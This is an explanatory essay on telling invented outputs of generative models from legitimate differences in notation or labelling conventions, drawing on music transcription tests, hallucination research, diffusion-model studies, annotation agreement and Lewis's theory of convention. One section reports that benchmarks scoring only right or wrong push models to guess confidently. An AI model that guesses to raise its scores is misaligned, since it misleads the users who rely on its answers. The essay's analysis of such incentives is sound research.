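# Telling invented outputs of generative models from legitimate differences in specialist conventions

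## Why is an invented answer hard to tell from an unfamiliar convention?

People use generative models, programs that produce text, images, music or code on request, for specialist work such as assigning codes to medical records, transcribing old manuscripts or naming the chords in a song. Evaluators usually check that work by comparing it with an expert's answer. When the two differ, the model may have made something up, which researchers call hallucination, or it may have given a correct answer in a form that expert does not use. This problem arises wherever a field has more than one accepted way of writing things down.

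In *Typesetting sheet music with AI*, the blogger John D. Cook gave two chatbots, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, an image of a jazz excerpt and asked for code that would reproduce it in LilyPond, a language for typesetting music. Grok's version contained both invented output and a legitimate difference in convention. Its notes were almost unrelated to those in the image. Its chord symbols, which tell an accompanist what harmony to play, were correct, but it marked a major seventh chord (on C, the notes C, E, G and B) with the sign Δ, where the original used another notation. Cook remarks that both notations are common.

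A program that compared this page with the original sign by sign would have marked both the notes and the Δ as wrong. Cook could tell that only the notes were wrong because he had the image and knew two ways of writing the chord. His other test suggests that this is much harder without the image. Given a single measure of Bach, Grok produced eight measures that were in Bach's style but bore no resemblance to the original, and a listener who had never seen the source would have had little reason to object. A reader new to jazz charts, on the other hand, might well mistake a correct Δ for a misprint. Some inventions are easier to catch. For example, ChatGPT's version of the jazz excerpt, which also had correct chords, ended on a measure of seven and a half beats. These tests covered only two images and two chatbots, so they provide little evidence of how often any of this happens.

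### The terms

A generative model contains a large number of values, which training adjusts until the model's output resembles a collection of examples called the training data. For a language model, the examples are mostly text. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, produces a program that assigns a probability to each possible response. The model answers by sampling from those probabilities, and it doesn't look anything up unless developers attach a search tool or a database.

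A label is a name or code that someone attaches to an item, such as a diagnosis code on a hospital record or a chord symbol on a moment in a recording. The people who attach labels are called annotators. A reference annotation is the expert-made answer against which evaluators score a model's output. Many researchers call it the "ground truth", which makes it easy to forget that a person wrote the answer, often under instructions that settled points on which other experts would have chosen differently.

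An invented output is plausible content that a model presents as fact although neither its input nor established knowledge supports it. (Researchers define hallucination in different ways, and some definitions compare an output with the training data instead of the truth.) A convention is a way of naming, coding or transcribing that an identifiable group of experts follows consistently and that could have been different. The Δ is a convention because jazz musicians consistently use it for the same chord and nothing about the sound requires a triangle. The identifiable group matters most in practice. Anyone can claim after the fact that an odd answer follows some convention, but the claim is true only if a group of experts actually writes that way.

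A mismatch can also have duller causes. The expert may have slipped, which makes it an annotation error, or the model may have miscounted.

Inventions are hard to spot largely because they tend to follow the conventions of their field. Software provides clear examples, because a function either exists in a library or does not. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give the example of a call to `pandas.read_jsonl` in *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring method) for invented claims in law, research, medicine and coding. Pandas, a widely used Python library for handling data, has functions named `read_csv` and `read_json`, so a programmer would expect to find `read_jsonl` for the related JSONL file format, but it does not exist. The invented name fits the pandas naming style, whereas the legitimate Δ did not match the style of the page it came from, so how familiar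 an answer looks is a poor guide to whether it is true.

### Why models invent

Models sometimes produce falsehoods because their training data contain falsehoods, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors would arise even from error-free data. The argument compares producing an answer with the apparently easier task of judging one.

Divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and suppose that the training data come only from V. Now set a yes-or-no test: is this response valid? Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can serve as a judge in this test. One counts a response as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

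error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates above the threshold and those responses' actual share of the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because while a gap remains, scaling those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's fit to the data. When both terms are small, a model that cannot separate valid from invalid responses must generate errors at roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges responses.

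Judging whether an answer is correct fails for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates. A model can only have picked up a birthday from a text that gave it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it was known. In three attempts, the model gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues also derive an error rate for arbitrary facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a model that has only been pretrained to give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate the total probability of things not seen at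 all.

Invention is still avoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered questions from a fixed table and returned "I don't know" to everything else, though it would be a bad model of language.

A more important limit for the study of conventions is that the theory takes the line between V and E as given. The birthday result assumes a single way of writing each fact, and Kalai and colleagues add that hallucinations may be even more frequent where there are several. They also set aside errors that depend on something outside the prompt and the response, such as what the user had in mind. Cook's chord symbols are one such case. His prompt asked for code "corresponding to" the image, and whether Δ corresponds to another sign for the same chord depends on whether he wanted the harmony or the exact typography.

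### How scoring rewards a guess

After pretraining, developers train a model further, often to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know"; the tenth gives at most partial credit.

If a model's best answer to a question has a 10% chance of being correct, and a correct answer earns one point while an error loses none, guessing earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points on average. Abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better, as it would be at any chance above zero. If an error loses three points, the same guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 on average, and abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the instructions of mainstream tests. For a required confidence t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), which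 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A penalty of three corresponds to t = 0.75 (their text prints two for this threshold, but their formula gives three).

Current models differ greatly in how readily they guess. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not give a correct answer on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge launched in October 2026, it gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. A month earlier, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining cases were all abstentions, or mostly abstentions with some partly correct answers. The newer version has fewer easy questions, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

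Where conventions vary, penalties for errors can discourage correct answers. Suppose a model correctly identifies a major seventh chord in a field where half the charts write it one way and half the other, but the grader accepts only the sign in the reference. If the model has no hint as to which sign that is, its answer has a 50% chance of matching. With one point for a match, a three-point penalty for a mismatch and zero for "I don't know", answering has an expected score of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The best policy is therefore to say "I don't know" about a chord that the model has right. The penalty can discourage inventions without also discouraging correct answers only if the grader can already recognise two notations for the same thing.

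### Measuring agreement between annotators

How far a reference annotation deserves trust depends partly on whether a second expert would have written the same thing. Experts in many fields often would not. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, but some of that agreement would occur even if both labelled at random. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

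kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Two annotators who each use both labels equally often would agree by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the items. If they actually agree on 0.8, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

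Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. To test their automatic grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from model answers. The students agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the cited source supported the claim. If each student had accepted half of the claims, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be 0.85. If each had accepted 90%, chance would produce 82% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.58.

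A more troublesome property for conventions is that kappa can give annotators who agree about the music the same score as annotators who label at random. Two musicians might label a set of major seventh chords and hear every chord identically, but one always writes Δ and the other always writes "maj7". Their labels never match. Chance agreement is also zero, since neither ever uses the other's sign, so kappa is (0 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0. A low kappa shows that annotators' labels differ, but somebody has to look at the labels to find out whether the annotators were careless, disagreed about the music, or used different notations.

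### What confusion costs

Mistaking an invented output for a convention may do little damage in software, because a call to a function that does not exist fails as soon as someone runs it. But a false code in a patient's record or a manuscript reading that no scribe wrote causes no such failure, and a later reader may well take either for the work of a careful specialist with unfamiliar habits.

The opposite mistake is to mark a correct answer wrong because it follows a different convention. A benchmark that does this understates what a model can do. Developers who train against its scores will push the model towards the conventions of the experts who wrote the reference answers, and the model will then serve users who follow other conventions less well, even as its scores improve.

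Automatic graders can make both kinds of mistake. Fan and colleagues describe how this can happen in SAFE, an earlier system that checks claims against short extracts from web searches. It may reject a true claim because the supporting passage lies outside the extract, or accept a false one because an extract contains an ambiguous phrase. SAFE matched the students' consensus on whether sources supported the claims 81.8% of the time. Fan and colleagues' own grader, which reads the full text of sources, reached 87.9%, still below the students' agreement with each other. Both graders were checking facts, which a source either supports or does not. With conventions, reducing one kind of mistake also tends to increase the other. A grader that demands the reference's exact signs will reject every Δ, but if it is loosened to accept anything in the right style, it will also accept eight measures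 of imitation Bach.

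## What does it mean to lack support in the training data, and can it be checked?

An obvious way to tell an invention from an unfamiliar convention is to search the model's training data. If jazz musicians really write Δ for a major seventh chord, the sign should appear there many times, while a sign the model made up should not appear at all. Some researchers define hallucination by this test. Others define it differently, so a claim that a model hallucinates less than its predecessor means little unless we know which definition the evaluators used.

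### Four meanings of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" shifted. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. In summarisation it came to cover any statement that the source document does not support, including true ones. Once people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a document, many researchers took it to mean a fluent but false statement. These meanings can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a user supplies a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. If the model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, the reply is true but unfaithful to the passage.

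Another definition of hallucination compares the output with the training data. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies it to answers that do not depend on a supplied document, and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with the world. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics, although the Paris Games have since taken place. *HalluLens* classes this answer as factually wrong but not hallucinated, because it agrees with what the model learned. If the model describes the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, the paper classes the description as a hallucination.

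This definition is attractive because it depends only on what the training data contain, so nobody has to settle what is true. It is also very lenient, because Bang and colleagues accept any statement that some part of the training data supports, even a controversial one. A chord sign that appears once, in a careless score, would count as supported, just as Δ does. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, applies a similar criterion more strictly. Its category of "procedural hallucination" includes responses in which every statement is correct but has no proper basis in the training data.

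Researchers on image generation often use "hallucination" in a fourth sense, for an output that lies outside the support of the data distribution. The data distribution describes, in probabilities, the process that produced the training examples, and its support is everything that process could have produced. A picture of a hand with eight fingers lies outside the support, but a photograph of a stranger's hand can lie inside it even if it is absent from the training data, because the photographers could have met that person.

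In the September 2025 blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. Some errors do far more damage than others. For example, a false note that a patient was vomiting matters more than the same note about the patient's wife. Readers may also disagree on whether there is an error. One basketball report stated that the Bucks' frontcourt "did most of the damage". Some readers marked this as a hallucination and others did not, because some take "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. Neither group was wrong, since they were following different conventions.

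Reiter himself proposes counting any statement that leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally true. In one report, a sentence about the Grizzlies' leading scorer came just before "Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Under this proposal, the definition depends on the reader's conventions. The same sentence about the frontcourt could mislead a reader who counts two players in it but not one who counts three.

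Liu, Gangal and colleagues try to unify the definitions by asking evaluators to specify a reference world (what is true for the task), a view (how much of that world the model can see), and a conflict policy (which source prevails when sources disagree). An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. A claim can also be judged "unknown", which does not count against the model. In Cook's jazz excerpt, Δ is correct if the reference world contains only harmonies, but wrong if it contains the printed signs. The scheme does not determine which world suits a music copyist, but evaluators must choose one before scoring.

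Evaluators who prefer the training-data definition can seldom search the data. *HalluLens* builds its questions about real things from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it, and tests models on unseen material by asking about things that do not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls this a documented approximation of what the training data cover. The approximation is sensible for encyclopaedic facts but helps little with specialist notation that Wikipedia does not use.

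### Support as a region of probability

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, gave the idea of support a formal version that later researchers still use. Write q(x) for the probability density of an output x under the true data distribution. The hallucination set is then

H = {x : q(x) ≤ ε}

where ε is zero or vanishingly small. Aithal and colleagues actually wrote q(x) < ε, but a density is never negative, so with ε = 0 their set would be empty. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When to Lock Attention*, restate the definition with ≤.

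The definition was meant for diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In effect, such a model learns the score, the slope of the logarithm of the density. At every point, the score gives the direction in which the data become more likely.

To find out where hallucinations come from, Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1,000 steps on single numbers instead of images. They drew 50,000 training numbers from a true distribution made up of three equally likely bell curves, or modes, centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.5 is therefore ten standard deviations from the nearest centre. They then generated 100 million numbers with the model and counted those more than six standard deviations from the nearest centre as hallucinations. The true distribution would yield about 0.2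 of these in 100 million draws, but the model produced numbers throughout the gaps between neighbouring modes.

Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation and trace it to the score. The true score points down towards the peak at 1 for numbers just below 1.5 and up towards the peak at 2 for numbers just above it, so it changes almost in a jump. A neural network learns a smoother curve that pushes only weakly near the midpoint, so a number that drifts there during generation may stay there. No interpolation occurred when they generated numbers with the true score. With the learned score, it became rarer as they added training data or steps, and far fewer numbers fell in the gap above 2 after they moved the third peak from 3 to 4.

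Similar failures appeared in images. A model trained on drawings with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon sometimes drew two squares, and a model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers. Aithal and colleagues also attribute the extra fingers to mode interpolation. The evidence is weaker here, because nobody can write down q for photographs of hands and compare the learned score with the true one.

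They also turned the mechanism into a detector. At each step, a diffusion model's output implies a prediction of the finished, noise-free sample, written x̂₀. For a number near a peak, this prediction settles well before the end. For a number stuck between peaks, it keeps changing. The detection score is the variance of the prediction over a window of steps from T₁ to T₂:

Hal(x) = (1/|T₂ − T₁|) × Σ (x̂₀ at step i − average x̂₀)²

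A high score suggests a hallucination. In the experiment with numbers, a filter based on this score removed 95% of hallucinations and kept 98% of valid outputs. In the experiment with hands, it removed 80% of hallucinations and kept 81% of valid outputs. Aithal and colleagues had labelled 88 generated hands as normal and 40 as having missing or extra fingers, so the filter removed about 32 bad images and about 17 good ones.

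Zeng and colleagues have since applied the score to video editing, where their system keeps the background closer to the original footage when the variance is high. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) adapts the score to series of measurements. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) supports the proposed mechanism by comparing two ways of running a diffusion model. DDPM adds fresh noise during generation, which can move a sample out of the region around the midpoint, while DDIM adds none and hallucinates more.

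The score has had mixed results as a detector. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 generated hands and found it highly effective, although an estimate of how many independent directions the model has for varying an image did better. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues, 2025) found it much less effective. Discarding 10% of outputs by variance reduced hallucinations by 12% and 18% on two collections of drawn shapes and by 9% on hands, while discarding a random 10% without replacing them would reduce hallucinations by 10% on average. The paper's own method, which steers each image towards a single mode during generation, reduced them by 74%, 73% and 45%.

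Whether an output lacks support depends on which collection it is compared with, as the two collections of shapes show. Images in Single Shapes contain one to three copies of the same shape and never mix shapes. Images in Mixed Shapes may combine a triangle, a square and a pentagon but never repeat one. A picture of two triangles is therefore valid for Single Shapes and a hallucination for Mixed Shapes, while a triangle beside a square is valid only for Mixed Shapes. Similarly, if a model learned chord symbols solely from musicians who write "maj7", a Δ would be outside the support of its training data even though the symbol is legitimate.

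Even within one collection, an output that falls in a gap between the examples need not be an error. Triaridis and colleagues point out that a model can interpolate between skin tones and produce a normal hand that resembles nobody in the data, whereas interpolating between finger positions can produce an extra finger. Telling which gaps are harmless requires knowledge of hands, which in practice people supply by eye. In *RODS*, Tian, Jin and colleagues (2025) use a different measure of instability to look for hallucinations in generated faces and hands. Members of their laboratory labelled the faces by "human perception, common sense, and visual plausibility". Judging by eye works for fingers, which almost anyone can count, but it would not work for medieval abbreviations or diagnosis codes, where the people who know what is normal are the same experts whose conventions differ.

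### Tracing errors back to the training text

For text, researchers can search the training data directly. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did this in *HALOGEN* to explain errors that language models had already made. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, scientific references and summaries. An automatic checker splits each response into small units, such as one imported software package or one cited paper, and compares each unit with a source of truth chosen for the domain. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. GPT-4 hallucinated between 4% and 86% of units, depending on the task. Newer models have superseded all 14, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the error classification remains useful.

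Ravichander and colleagues sort errors by what the training data contained:

- In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the data and the model still got it wrong.
- In a Type B error, the data contained the incorrect fact, or a fact that becomes wrong outside its original context.
- In a Type C error, the data contained neither, and the model generalised too far.

An error can belong to both A and B. A corpus, or collection of texts, might include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites' claims that he was born in Kenya.

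Invented software packages were often Type B. The checker marked a package as hallucinated if the Python Package Index, a public catalogue, did not list it. The share of these names that appeared in a training corpus ranged from 38% (28 of 73) for OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data, to 72% (21 of 29) for the largest Llama 3 model, although these samples are small. The other developers had not disclosed their data, so Ravichander and colleagues searched public web collections that the models might have learned from. They read some of the matching documents and found that a name might belong to a file in someone's own project, a package that had since been abandoned, a function inside another package, or a program in a different language.

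Some of the names flagged as hallucinations belonged to real packages that the index lists under another name. For example, `rest_framework` is the correct name for importing a popular package listed as `djangorestframework`. Other flagged names, such as `your_module`, look like placeholders that tutorial writers expect readers to replace. Tracing the names to the training data showed that the checker had counted some legitimate conventions as inventions.

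Type A errors were common when models named the colleges that US senators had attended. For a sample of 500 wrong answers, Ravichander and colleagues checked whether the corpus included a Wikipedia article with the correct college. For the Llama models, it usually did, even though the models had attached a real college to the wrong person.

The results differed when the prompts asked about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Some models described the meetings. Ravichander and colleagues rarely found both names in one document, so the models probably had no text to copy the story from. In summaries, by contrast, most errors had little to do with the training data. Among the better models, 83% of the hallucinated statements the researchers examined came from misreading the supplied text.

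The three types apply only to outputs that a checker has already found to be wrong. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, asked whether searching the training data could find the errors. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train the RedPajama family of open models, and counted how often short sequences from each question and answer occurred there. On open-ended quiz questions, counts for the question's wording reached about 0.6 at separating correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability that the model gave to its answer separated them better.

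Combining the two helped only a little in most tests. On the quiz collection TriviaQA, a small decision tree classified 78.1% of answers correctly with the counts and 77.3% without them. Very frequent answers were often wrong, perhaps because the models were repeating stock phrases. The scoring may also have made the signal less clear, because in the main results any answer that did not exactly match a reference counted as a hallucination, including correct answers in an unexpected form.

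### Searching a whole training set

*OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that makes such searches fast enough to run while a user waits. The tool takes a response from one of the OLMo models and displays training documents that share wording with it. The training data for the largest model covered contain 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

The program first finds every maximal verbatim span, which is a run of tokens that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer run that also does. A span cannot continue past the end of a sentence or start in the middle of a word. Comparing every possible run with trillions of tokens would take far too long, so the program uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To find the longest match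 that begins at a given token, the program looks up the rest of the response from that token onward. The index usually doesn't contain that exact text, but the passage that matches it for longest is always next to where it would have been. The program needs only one lookup per token, and the lookups can run at the same time.

Next, the program filters out common spans. It multiplies the frequencies of all the tokens in each span, so long spans and spans with unusual words get low values. It then keeps the spans with the lowest values. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the response, so a response of 458 tokens would keep 23 spans. For each of these, the program retrieves up to ten training documents, picking at random if more than ten match. It then merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary fits the whole conversation. In a test with 98 conversations,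 whose responses averaged 458 tokens, matching and retrieval took 4.46 seconds on average.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that retrieving a document doesn't show that it caused the output or that the output is correct. The model might have written the same words without that document, and the document might be unreliable or mean something different in context. A match can also be trivial. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) wrote an open version of the search and used it on three models, including one from the newer OLMo 3 family. When the models continued ordinary sentences, most of the outputs that appeared in full in a training document were short phrases such as "Thank you!".

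The method also works better for prose than for labels such as chord symbols or diagnosis codes. A label may be only a few tokens long, and the rarity filter favours long spans, so it will often drop a label unless the surrounding words match too. An evaluator can search the index for the label alone, but will find only that spelling, so a search for "maj7" misses charts that mark the same chord with Δ.

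For most models, nobody outside the company can run the search. Barmina and colleagues note that it requires complete public training data, which most models with downloadable weights lack. The leading commercial developers do not publish their data either. Scale is another obstacle. The index for OLMo 3 covers about six trillion tokens, takes up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time. With a closed model, an evaluator can search a public collection instead, as Ravichander and colleagues did. A match there shows that the wording exists, but a failed search proves very little, because the developer may have used texts that the public collection lacks.

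### Three test cases

Even if an evaluator could search all of a model's training data, missing support would still be an unreliable sign of error. For example, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes rules for deriving a compound's name from its structure. When chemists make a compound for the first time, its systematic name may never have appeared in print, but anyone who knows the rules can work it out.

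Language models can do this too. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) gave models the structures of drug-like molecules and asked for their IUPAC names. The models that reasoned step by step, now superseded, got 29% to 44% right. Because one molecule can have several valid names, Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a separate program could convert back into the intended structure. Their molecules came from an existing database, so some of the names may have been in the training data. That doubt does not arise with *NISPO* (2026), a conventional program that builds names from coded rules and learns from no examples, so its correct names cannot depend on support in training data.

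A correct new name arises in the same way as a Type C error in the classification of Ravichander and colleagues. Neither the right name nor a wrong one was in the training data, and the model generalised, in this case correctly.

A defender of the criterion could answer that the naming rules, together with thousands of other names, support the new one. This is a reasonable meaning of support, and a chemist would justify the name in a similar way. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* takes a similar position, accepting statements that follow logically from the training data. But a search for matching words cannot show that a name follows from the rules. Someone has to apply the rules to the structure, and that person then knows whether the name is right without looking at the training data.

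The opposite case occurs in software, where an answer can appear in the training data and still be wrong. Suppose a model generates code for a programmer that imports `my_adapter` because several projects in its training data do so. Each of those projects had its own file of that name, but the programmer has no such file, so the program fails. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, this would not count as a hallucination, since part of the training data supports the line. Finding more copies of the line in the corpus would make the mistake look better supported without making the code run.

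The remaining case is a real label on the wrong item. Ravichander and colleagues could search for the pairing of senator and college because public documents record it. Specialists mostly use models to label items that no public document describes, such as yesterday's hospital record or a letter that an archive has just scanned. If a model gives the code for type 1 diabetes to a new patient who has type 2, the code will appear many times in the training data, but the patient will not appear at all. The same would be true if the model gave the correct code, so only the patient's record can show which code is right.

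Missing support is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for error. It is most useful as a clue for well-documented facts, where the training data should contain some trace of a true answer, and less useful the more a task involves applying rules or labelling new items.

A search can still show that a model did not invent something. If an evaluator suspects that a model made up the triangle in a chord symbol, finding it in a few dozen jazz charts rules that out. The charts alone do not show that the triangle is a convention, since a name like `my_adapter` might also appear in dozens of projects and refer to something different in each.

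## When is a departure from the reference a legitimate convention?

To show that the Δ in those charts is a convention, an evaluator would have to check whether the musicians who write it all mean the same chord. That requires studying how experts label things, and experts differ for both good and bad reasons.

### Variation and error

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, which arises even when annotators give their best judgement. Annotation errors, by contrast, come from causes such as a lapse of attention. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both be right. Dataset builders usually collect several labels for each item and keep only the most common one, which discards both errors and valid minority labels. The paper is a position paper with no experiments.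 It leaves open how to tell an error from a hard case, and Plank calls for theoretical work on that question.

Valid variation can come from the item, the annotator's judgement or the guidelines. The opening chord of the Beatles' "A Hard Day's Night" is a famously ambiguous item. *Annotator subjectivity in harmony annotations of popular music* (Koops, de Haas and colleagues, 2019) lists published labels for it including G7sus4, G11sus4 and D minor 11th. George Harrison, who played on the record, described it as an F with a G on top, and said you would have to ask Paul McCartney about the bass note.

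Experts can label a chord differently even when the notes are fairly clear. Koops and colleagues had four professional musicians label the chords of 50 pop songs by ear. At one point in Rick James's "Super Freak", the musicians were divided between A minor and A minor seventh. They agreed on the notes A, C and E, but not on whether a G mattered enough to include.

Different guidelines can produce different labels even when annotators agree about the item. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Different Tastes of Entities*, looked for the causes of differences in named entity recognition, the task of marking the names in a text and sorting them into persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class. Their English data was a well-known collection of Reuters news from 1996 and 1997 that several teams had since relabelled. They examined 200 names whose labels differed between the original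 and the latest revision, and attributed 160 of the differences (80%) to changed guidelines, 21 to annotator error and 19 to ambiguous text. For example, the original labelled national sports teams as locations and the revision labelled them as organisations, so the label on "Australia" in a match report could change even if everyone agreed that the word referred to the team.

The proportions were different elsewhere. In Danish, where two teams had labelled the same texts, 62 of 118 differences came from guidelines and 49 from errors. Most of those errors concerned pairs of sports clubs joined by a hyphen, such as "Vejle-Ikast". Peng and colleagues had removed the special labels for parts of compound words so that they could compare languages, which may have made such cases harder to classify. In Bavarian, they compared two annotators' labels before anyone had reconciled them, and classed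 43 of 64 differences (67%) as errors. At least for names, a mismatch is therefore more likely to reflect a difference in guidelines when the dataset has been revised many times than when it is new.

These counts depend on judgement too. When two assessors independently sorted 50 of the English differences by cause, their kappa was 0.62. They found it hardest to decide whether a difference arose because the text had too little context or because the annotator knew too little. The name "William Hill", for instance, could refer to a businessman or to the bookmaker he founded.

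Whether a label is an error can also depend on the annotator's instructions. Two Bavarian annotators differed over whether Edeka, a supermarket chain, was a location or an organisation when someone was going there. Peng and colleagues counted this as an error because the Bavarian guidelines settled the point, but they note that in the English data the same difference would have counted as a change of guidelines. Likewise, if the prompt specifies one convention and the model uses another, the model has made a mistake, although it has invented nothing. If the prompt leaves the choice open, the evaluator has no good reason to accept only the reference's convention.

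### Why an arbitrary choice binds

The best-known philosophical account of conventions, David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), starts from what game theorists call a coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they do not. Neither cares which restaurant it is, but each has a reason to go to Luigi's if they expect the other to be there.

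Lewis defines a convention as a regularity R in how the members of a population P behave in a recurring situation S. Everyone follows R and expects the others to follow it. Their preferences are roughly the same, and each wants everyone to follow R as long as nearly everyone else does. There must also be an alternative, R′, that is incompatible with R and that they would have been just as ready to follow if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

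This explains how a convention can be arbitrary and still bind a group. In his foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine described the keynote of conventionality as "a certain indifference". But a copyist who works for a band that reads Δ has a reason to write Δ, because the pianist may play the wrong chord if the copyist switches to a private sign.

Critics have attacked almost every part of the definition, and some objections matter for judging labels. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. Their language is still conventional. An expert who has seen only one notation may likewise call every other notation a mistake, so one expert's rejection of a label is weak evidence against it. Margaret Gilbert pointed out that a convention can survive even if most people neglect it, as with thank-you notes after dinner parties.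 Cailin O'Connor argues that arbitrariness comes in degrees. If one notation is easier to read or learn than its rival, the choice between them is only partly conventional.

### Four tests

An evaluator cannot observe what a whole profession expects and prefers. Lewis's account does, however, suggest signs that an evaluator can look for:

1. An identifiable group of experts uses the convention.
2. The group applies it consistently.
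3. Someone can state its rule.
4. A reader can translate a label into the rival convention without changing what it says about the item.

The group in the first test corresponds to what Lewis calls a population, and consistency to what he calls a regularity. The group need not have a name, and we can sometimes identify it from statistics on who uses the same labels. Consistency rules out names like `my_adapter`, which many projects use, but each for a different file. Lewis and Gilbert both allow for lapses, so an occasional exception should not count against a convention.

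The translation test comes from Lewis's alternative R′. If two conventions are equally good ways of saying something, a reader who knows both should be able to translate one into the other. This test is the best at separating conventions from inventions, because translating a made-up label either fails or produces a false statement.

Requiring a rule that someone can state goes beyond Lewis, who wrote that people follow conventions that they "cannot describe". Native speakers follow rules of grammar that only linguists can put into words. The test requires a rule because, without one, an evaluator cannot predict how the group would label the next item, and so cannot tell whether a model is following the convention or has matched it by luck. Anyone may state the rule, including an outsider who has studied the group. If nobody has stated it yet, the case remains unproven, but the lack of a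 stated rule is not evidence that the model invented the label.

The tests apply to labelling conventions, so a label can follow a convention that passes all of them and still be wrong, like a genuine diagnosis code on the wrong patient's record. The evaluator should therefore translate the model's answer into the reference's convention before comparing them. If they then match, they differed only in convention; otherwise, the evaluator has to re-examine the item.

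A new but sensible convention would fail the first test. Suppose a model marks every major seventh chord with a small square and explains the sign at the top of the page. The rule is clear and a reader can replace each square with a Δ, but no group of musicians writes that way. The convention also fails the second test as stated, because there is no group practice for it to be consistent with, although the model may use the square consistently. Some philosophers, including Henri Poincaré and Rudolf Carnap, seem to have thought that one person could establish a convention by stipulation. On Lewis's account that is not enough, because nobody expects anyone else to use the square. Still, the squares are not hallucinations, since they don't misrepresent the music. They are a proposed notation, which a client who wanted a readable chart could fairly reject.

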